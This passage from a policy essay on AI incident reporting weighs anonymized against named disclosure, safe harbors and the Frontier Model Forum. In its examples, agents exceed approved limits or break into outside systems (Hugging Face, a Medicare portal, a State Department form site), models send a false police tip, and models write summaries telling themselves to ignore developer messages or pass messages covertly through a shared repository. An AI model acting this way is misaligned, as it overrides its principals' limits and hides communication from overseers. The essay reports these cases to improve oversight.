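> On March 3, a calendar agent cancelled about eight times as many appointments as it was allowed to change without asking. Software that shortens long conversations had dropped the limit, and the agent reused an approval meant for a single change. One person was seriously harmed. We have fixed the fault and preserved the log.

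This has no names, places or illnesses, and neither agency could identify Lind without the developer's help. It mostly describes what the agent did, but the reference to an approval reveals a little of what she wrote, so a cautious lawyer would ask for her consent. She would probably give it, since she suffered from the fault. The developer could then also quote "tidy up next week".

Investigators would have to rely on the developer's account of the cause, because they could not see the missing 90 minutes of the log, in which Lind might have told the agent to stop asking questions. If they need the log, they can ask Lind for it, since neither the GDPR's transfer rules nor the Stored Communications Act stops a user from sharing her own words. The patients' details in the calendar tool's reply would still need to be removed.

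### Twenty million ChatGPT logs

A court can order a developer to produce logs even if no agency asks for them. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of conversations, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The publishers first asked for 120 million of them, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. It then proposed searching the sample and producing only the conversations that involved the publishers' work.

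Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations in de-identified form. In its objection to her order, OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the infringement claims, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations. But the publishers needed the others too, because OpenAI's defense depended partly on how people normally use ChatGPT.

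Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders on January 5, 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that Wang had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests" against relevance. Three safeguards supported the balance: the sample was a small part of the total, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order limited who could see it and how they could use it. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein also rejected OpenAI's search proposal. OpenAI had compared the logs to secret wiretaps, but Stein noted that users had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily.

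The court did not find that de-identification made the logs anonymous. At this scale, a method that failed only once in a thousand conversations would still expose people in 20,000 of them. The protective order addressed that remaining risk by limiting who could read the logs. A published incident log has no such order, so a receiving body cannot cite this case to show that similar redaction is enough for publication.

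The publishers soon wanted more than the sample. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversations and concealing for two years that it had tools to search them. In early November, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case needs a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

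### Deleting user data and preserving evidence

A duty to preserve evidence can override promises to delete it, as happened in the same lawsuit. In May 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to erase. The general obligation ended that September, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already preserved. A developer that deletes too much risks accusations like those the publishers made in July. But keeping everything breaks its promises to users and builds up a store of conversations that others can demand or steal.

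Under the GDPR, people can normally have their data erased, but the developer may refuse to the extent that it needs the data for legal claims or to meet an obligation under EU or national law. If Lind asked a week after the cancellations to have her conversation erased, the developer could keep that log because the injured patient might sue. It could not use the incident to justify keeping the logs of every customer with a calendar agent.

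A developer may erase the log of an incident before discovering the fault. If it erases deleted chats after 30 days and Lind deletes hers on the day of the incident, the log will be gone when the developer discovers the fault on day 40. Keeping all logs for a year would solve this but greatly reduce everyone else's privacy. It would be better for the software to set aside a log automatically when something unusual happens, such as an agent making 41 cancellations in a row, and to erase it after a short period if a reviewer finds nothing wrong.

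Once there is an incident, the developer should:

1. copy the affected log to a separate store that only the investigators can open, and record why it is there
2. keep the key to any codes elsewhere, so that someone who obtains the log does not also get the names
3. suspend automatic deletion for that log alone
4. set a date to review whether the evidence is still necessary, and delete it when it is not.

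The receiving body needs a deletion date too. If it keeps a full log after the developer erases its copy, anyone with a court order can get the log from the receiving body instead.

### Tumbler Ridge and disclosure to the police

Some conversations raise the question of whether the developer should have reported the user to the police. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its systems flagged violent content. OpenAI considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police at the time but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for a referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It contacted the police after the shooting.

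Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI and demanded changes. The company loosened its referral criteria and said it would have referred the account under the new ones. Privacy law had probably not been the obstacle, since Canada's federal act already allows a company to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. The dispute was about whether companies should be required to disclose in such cases, and how certain they should have to be.

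OpenAI's original threshold closely resembles the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act. That exception also allows disclosure only to a government body, which the act defines as an American one. If the act covers ChatGPT, an American developer that wants to give a user's messages to the Canadian police might have to go through a US agency or find another exception.

A lower threshold would catch more dangerous users but also report many harmless ones. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users in a country and ten of them are planning an attack. A filter detects nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users. The police would receive about 1,009 names, and only nine of those people would be planning an attack. Human reviewers can remove many of the false alarms, but they have to read private conversations to do so, and in June 2025 it was people who decided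 against a referral.

A warning to the police can't be anonymized, because they need the user's name. A developer should handle such warnings separately from incident records, with staff who can act within hours. A later incident record could explain why reviewers had not referred an account to the police, so that other developers could check their own thresholds. That record would not need the user's name or messages. Readers of a record about Tumbler Ridge would still know that it came from OpenAI, because the case received so much press coverage.

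## Choosing between confidential access, legal protection and named publication

Readers can trace some incidents to one firm however carefully the receiving body edits the record, combines it with others or delays its release. The body can then give each group of readers a different version, seek legal limits on how the report can be used against the firm, or publish the firm's name. It can also combine these options, depending on who needs to act on the record.

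### Giving each reader a different version

Kolt and colleagues propose that frontier developers report incidents and near misses to the government, to one another and to independent experts. The government would receive the developer's name, but the other developers and the experts would receive a version of the report without the name if the information could damage the developer's reputation. That version would describe the hazard but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data.

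In the dental clinic case, an agency would read that firm A's agent cancelled 41 appointments after MemoryFold lost a rule. Firm A's rivals would get the medium version of the record, which explains the fault without naming the firm or its tools. The public might get only the advice to make approvals expire.

Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that safety information overlaps with commercially sensitive information. For example, an explanation of how MemoryFold shortens conversations describes both a product and the cause of an accident. Kolt and colleagues also concede that readers may still infer who the developer is.

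One of their own rules makes this more likely, because only developers that contribute information would receive any. The rule rewards participation and stops others from benefiting without contributing, but it also means that the firm's closest rivals read the de-identified version. In the worked example with five firms, the public put the chance that firm A was the source at 68%, and firm B put it at 82%. Separate versions can keep the name from customers and journalists, but rivals will often work it out and may tell others. If each of four rivals independently had a 5% chance of leaking its guess about a record, the chance of at least one leak would be 19%.

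To persuade developers to join anyway, Kolt and colleagues suggest something like a bond, which each developer would pay before joining and get back in stages if it took part in good faith. In the made-up example about incentives, sharing an incident cost a firm $2.4 million on average when readers had an 80% chance of identifying the firm. A bond of more than $2.4 million would outweigh that cost if the exchange detected every withheld incident. If it detected only one in four, the bond would have to exceed $9.6 million.

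The government's version needs protection too. Kolt and colleagues want the agencies that receive it to have strong information security, technical expertise, independence and the authority to act. They add that a developer could send some information, such as evidence of dangerous capabilities, to only some agencies. Fewer officials would then know the developer's name, but an excluded agency might have been the one able to spot a pattern.

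### Sharing within the Frontier Model Forum

A smaller version of this already exists among companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that the industry group's member firms signed in March 2025. Under it, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about flaws in models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorized access to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

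| | Kolt and colleagues' proposal | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors | Any frontier developer | Six member firms |
| Recipients | Government, contributing developers, independent experts | The six firms; the Forum is exploring sharing with governments |
| Is the source hidden from other developers? | Yes, for damaging information | The brief describes no such step |
| Main protection | Removing the name and commercial details | Limits on how recipients use the information |

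The Forum lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security, such as improving safeguards, evaluations and incident response plans. Under these terms, firm B could use firm A's report to test its own approvals but not to win over firm A's customers. Restricting use is more realistic than trying to hide the source from five well-informed rivals. But the limits are hard to enforce, because people cannot forget what they have read. Firm B's sales staff could tell customers to ask every supplier whether its approvals expire, without mentioning firm A.

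According to the Forum, the first year of sharing led to concrete safety and security improvements at member firms, but its brief does not describe any. The breaches of 2026 suggest that private sharing has limits. The agreement was more than a year old when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, yet other developers found their own similar incidents only after OpenAI's public announcement. Members may have exchanged warnings privately, but any such warnings evidently did not lead everyone to check.

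The Forum distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting, in which a firm formally notifies an authority. It thinks near misses generally belong in voluntary channels, because broad reporting duties would make important cases harder to find. It also warns that firms will share less if joining a forum can trigger a duty to report. The research organization GovAI, by contrast, wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses. That could produce many trivial reports, but a voluntary system lets each firm decide which of its own failures to disclose. With so few developers, an agency can probably handle the extra reports more easily than it can discover failures that firms don't report.

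### Limiting what a report can cost the firm

A candid report describes what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that these details help anyone trying to prevent the next incident, but could help a plaintiff or prosecutor just as much.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends piloting safe harbors, which give firms legal protection if they meet set conditions, to encourage early and candid reports. It also recommends stricter requirements, including independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, rules on what data developers must preserve, and checks that they have made repairs. A firm would gain some legal protection but lose control over who investigates.

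Safe harbors differ widely in strength. Under a weak one, an agency promises not to use the report as evidence but can still fine the firm after learning the same facts elsewhere. A stronger one waives the fine, as the FAA does for pilots who meet its conditions. The strongest would also prevent injured people from suing. Kolt and colleagues support protection from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, and cite environmental and financial regulation as models.

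The main objection is that a safe harbor can protect negligence. Suppose it would cost firm A $2 million to make approvals expire. If it does nothing, there is a 50% chance of an accident that costs it $5 million in fines and compensation. The expected cost of doing nothing is $2.5 million, so the firm makes the repair. If a safe harbor removes $3 million in fines from any accident the firm reports, the expected cost of doing nothing falls to $1 million. The firm then saves money by leaving the fault alone and reporting any accident.

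A pilot therefore needs exclusions. A reasonable minimum would be to deny protection for:

- compensation claims by people who were harmed
- deliberate wrongdoing and gross negligence
- hazards that the firm knew about and failed to repair
- reports that are late, false or missing important facts
- retaliation against employees who raised concerns.

The agency should also remain free to use evidence it obtains without the report, such as the firm's own logs. Otherwise, a firm could report an incident just before investigators arrived and put everything they were about to find off limits.

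With these exclusions, the injured patient could still sue firm A, and the firm would probably lose its protection from fines because of the February warning. But if firms lose protection for hazards they knew about, managers have a reason to discourage engineers from writing warnings down. The agency could counter this by also protecting firms that report a warning promptly and repair the fault by an agreed date. If firm A had reported the problem in February and agreed to fix it by April, it would have kept its protection when the accident happened in March.

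A firm that faces few penalties also has little reason to report in exchange for a safe harbor. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents hack others on their own initiative, because the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof of intentional access. The injured patient could still try a negligence claim, but firm A would gain very little from a promise not to prosecute it for hacking. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harms, "with no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop of a proposed framework for regulating frontier developers. A narrow safe harbor is compatible with this, but it will attract reports only if firms would otherwise face real liability.

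One government's promise not to penalize a firm does not bind another government. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, and Fischer and Presta report that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. An American safe harbor would not have prevented that investigation. Within the United States, a federal agency's promise would not by itself stop a state attorney general or an injured customer from suing.

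It will be hard to tell whether a pilot works, because there are few firms and a rise in reports could mean either more candor or more incidents. A better measure than the number of reports would be the share of incidents discovered by outsiders that the responsible firm had already reported. If researchers found ten incidents in a year and firms had already reported eight of them to the agency, the safe harbor would seem to be working.

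### Publishing the name

A de-identified record is of little use to someone choosing a product. CalMatters, a California news organization, notes that the public will not learn from the state's anonymized report which AI models pose the threats it describes. A dentist who read in such a report that an agent had cancelled 41 appointments could not tell whether it was the agent that runs their own calendar. If the report named firm A, the dentist could switch the agent off or ask the firm whether it had fixed the fault.

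Names and dates also let outsiders check a developer's conduct. In one incident that Anthropic disclosed, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that the model sent it in July, Anthropic detected it in late September and the police heard about it in early October. The police criticized the delay, which they could do because they knew whose model it was and when each step happened. A receiving body would have removed both facts to protect the firm.

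Naming the firm that had an incident also clears its rivals. In *The Courtesy Regime*, harmoniousdiscourse recounts that after the July breach, even Hugging Face did not know which model had driven the agent until OpenAI identified itself. If readers had suspected five developers equally until then, the four innocent ones would together have carried 80% of the suspicion. Anonymity can likewise shift part of the reputational damage from the firm that had the incident to firms that did not, and those firms never agreed to bear it.

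A firm that gives its name can also describe the fault in more detail. Fried and Sabin report that one of OpenAI's six disclosures in September concerned an unreleased model from its Astra family, which wrote summaries of its own context that included instructions to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another case, models in separate training runs used OpenAI's internal Artifactory repository, a store for software files, as a message board. An editor hiding the source would have removed "Astra" and perhaps "Artifactory", but an engineer elsewhere who uses the same kind of repository would want to know that it can carry messages between supposedly isolated models.

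Anthropic's October disclosures were similarly specific. A model Anthropic was testing was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. According to Hoefer, it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, and the department processed none of them. It would have been almost impossible to hide the developer's identity from the State Department by anonymizing this record, because the department could look up the applications.

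These disclosures show that developers can name themselves and stay in business. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in the same month. But OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to publish, so these cases don't show how they would treat a more embarrassing incident or one that was easier to hide. An OpenAI researcher told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no common disclosure standards.

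In other cases, companies were slow to disclose incidents. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached the government's Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had found no information on a Google DeepMind framework for reporting serious incidents. According to CalMatters, a Stanford group that studied 13 AI companies before SB 53 took effect found that only three regularly reported incidents.

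Voluntary naming also makes the most open firms look the most dangerous. A buyer who counted public incidents in autumn 2026 would have found many at OpenAI and Anthropic and few at developers that had disclosed nothing. A rule that required naming every firm with a serious incident would remove some of this unfairness.

### How crash reports name companies

US regulators already publish incident records that name the companies in another small industry, automated vehicles. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies that make or operate these vehicles to report certain crashes. Under changes that took effect in June 2025, they must report the most serious crashes within five days and many of the others monthly. The agency publishes the company's name, the vehicle's make and model, the month and city of the crash, and the severity of any injuries.

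But companies can ask the agency to withhold three items as confidential business information: the version of the driving software, whether the vehicle was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. In 2025, Tesla had the narratives of its robotaxi crashes withheld, while Waymo's were public.

A redacted crash report shows the public who had the crash but not why it happened, so it supports accountability better than learning. A de-identified AI record does the reverse. An equivalent of the crash report for the dental clinic incident would read "Firm A, scheduling agent, March, one person hospitalized". This would be useful to a buyer but not to an engineer, who would need to know the cause. A receiving body also could not publish that entry alongside the medium version of the same record, because readers would match the two and learn both the firm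 and the cause.

The crash data also show why incident counts published by company name need context. The agency's table does not give the distance each company has driven, so a company with a large fleet can look worse than a more dangerous one with a few cars. For AI agents, the equivalent of distance would be the number of tasks or hours of use. If firm A had 20 incidents in 100 million tasks and firm B had 3 in 5 million, firm B's rate would be three times as high. Developers may resist publishing their usage because it reveals how much business they do.

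### What federal officials have asked for

In autumn 2026, the US government pressed developers to report under their own names, but it left open what officials could do with the reports. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group of advisers, responded to Anthropic's disclosures in October by saying that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). According to Hoefer, the group then put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a process for developers to alert federal officials.

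That same week, NIST (technical standards), the NSA (intelligence) and CISA (cybersecurity) published voluntary federal guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. This includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company. The guidance also defines near misses, and both definitions are far broader than California's.

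The guidance lists notifying the government and sharing information publicly as separate practices, so a developer could tell the agencies more than it tells the public. Hoefer writes that the guidance also sets up channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies. But voluntary guidance cannot exempt a report from a public-records request or a court order. Developers who follow the guidance on preserving evidence and analyzing root causes will also create the documents that a plaintiff would want.

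Accounts of the task force's November meeting differ on legal protection. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story that draws on the administration's statement, describes options for letting critical infrastructure operators, such as banks and energy companies, report attacks without fear of legal consequences. For AI developers, it mentions only progress on national reporting standards. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) reports that the task force encouraged regulators not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's website, says the task force advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report incidents.

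The Reuters story is the most reliable of the three accounts, and it reports no promise to developers. Even if the other accounts are right, advice to agencies is weaker than a law and would not cover private lawsuits. A developer should get any promise of protection in writing before relying on it.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may also lapse. The Express Tribune reported in November that it was due to expire in December. Businesses and the government rely on the Act to exchange information about digital threats, and it protects some defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists sharing incident information as an area for future work.

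### A decision table

The table below is a proposal for when to publish a firm's name. It assumes that the receiving body always knows which firm had the incident and shares the name with any agency that has to respond. "Hidden" means that outsiders who test the draft give no firm more than a one-in-three chance of being the source. This guarantees at least three possible sources, because the chances must add up to 100%. "Exposed" means that they give at least one firm a higher chance than that.

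| Severity | Prior publicity | Possible sources | What other developers receive | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger continues | Any | Any number | The fault and the remedy, at once | A warning, with the name if users need it to protect themselves |
| Serious harm or access to outside systems, now contained | Event and firm known | One | Named record with technical detail | Named record, without details that would help attackers |
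| The same | Event known, firm unknown | Several, all under suspicion | The fault and the remedy, at once | The name, once the body has confirmed it |
| The same | None | Exposed | De-identified record, with limits on its use | Named record |
| The same | None | Hidden | De-identified record | De-identified record |
| Near miss | Event and firm known | One | Named record, if the firm agrees | Named record, if the firm agrees |
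| Near miss | None | Exposed | The fault and the remedy, with limits on their use | General advice |
| Near miss | None | Hidden | De-identified record | De-identified record, in a quarterly batch |

Near misses get gentler treatment in the table because often only the firm knows about them, and a firm that expects to be named publicly may stop looking for them. After serious harm, the people affected have a stronger claim to know who was responsible. The body should also name a firm if an investigation finds that the firm ignored a known hazard and someone was hurt, even if the record would otherwise have stayed hidden.

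Firms need to know these rules before they report. A body that has already promised anonymity should keep that promise unless the firm agrees to be named, because one broken promise could end voluntary reporting in such a small industry. If the information came from an employee, the body should still publish only facts that the firm has also supplied.

In the dental clinic case, the harm was serious, the danger is over and no newspaper has covered the incident. The receiving body would ask outsiders to guess the source from the medium version. If they gave firm A a 30% chance of being the source, the body would publish that version without the name. If they gave firm A a 50% chance, the body would name it and could then add the email launch and the shutdown. Other clinics could use those details to check whether the same agent had changed their calendars. Either way, if investigators confirmed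 that the firm had ignored the February warning, the public would learn its name.
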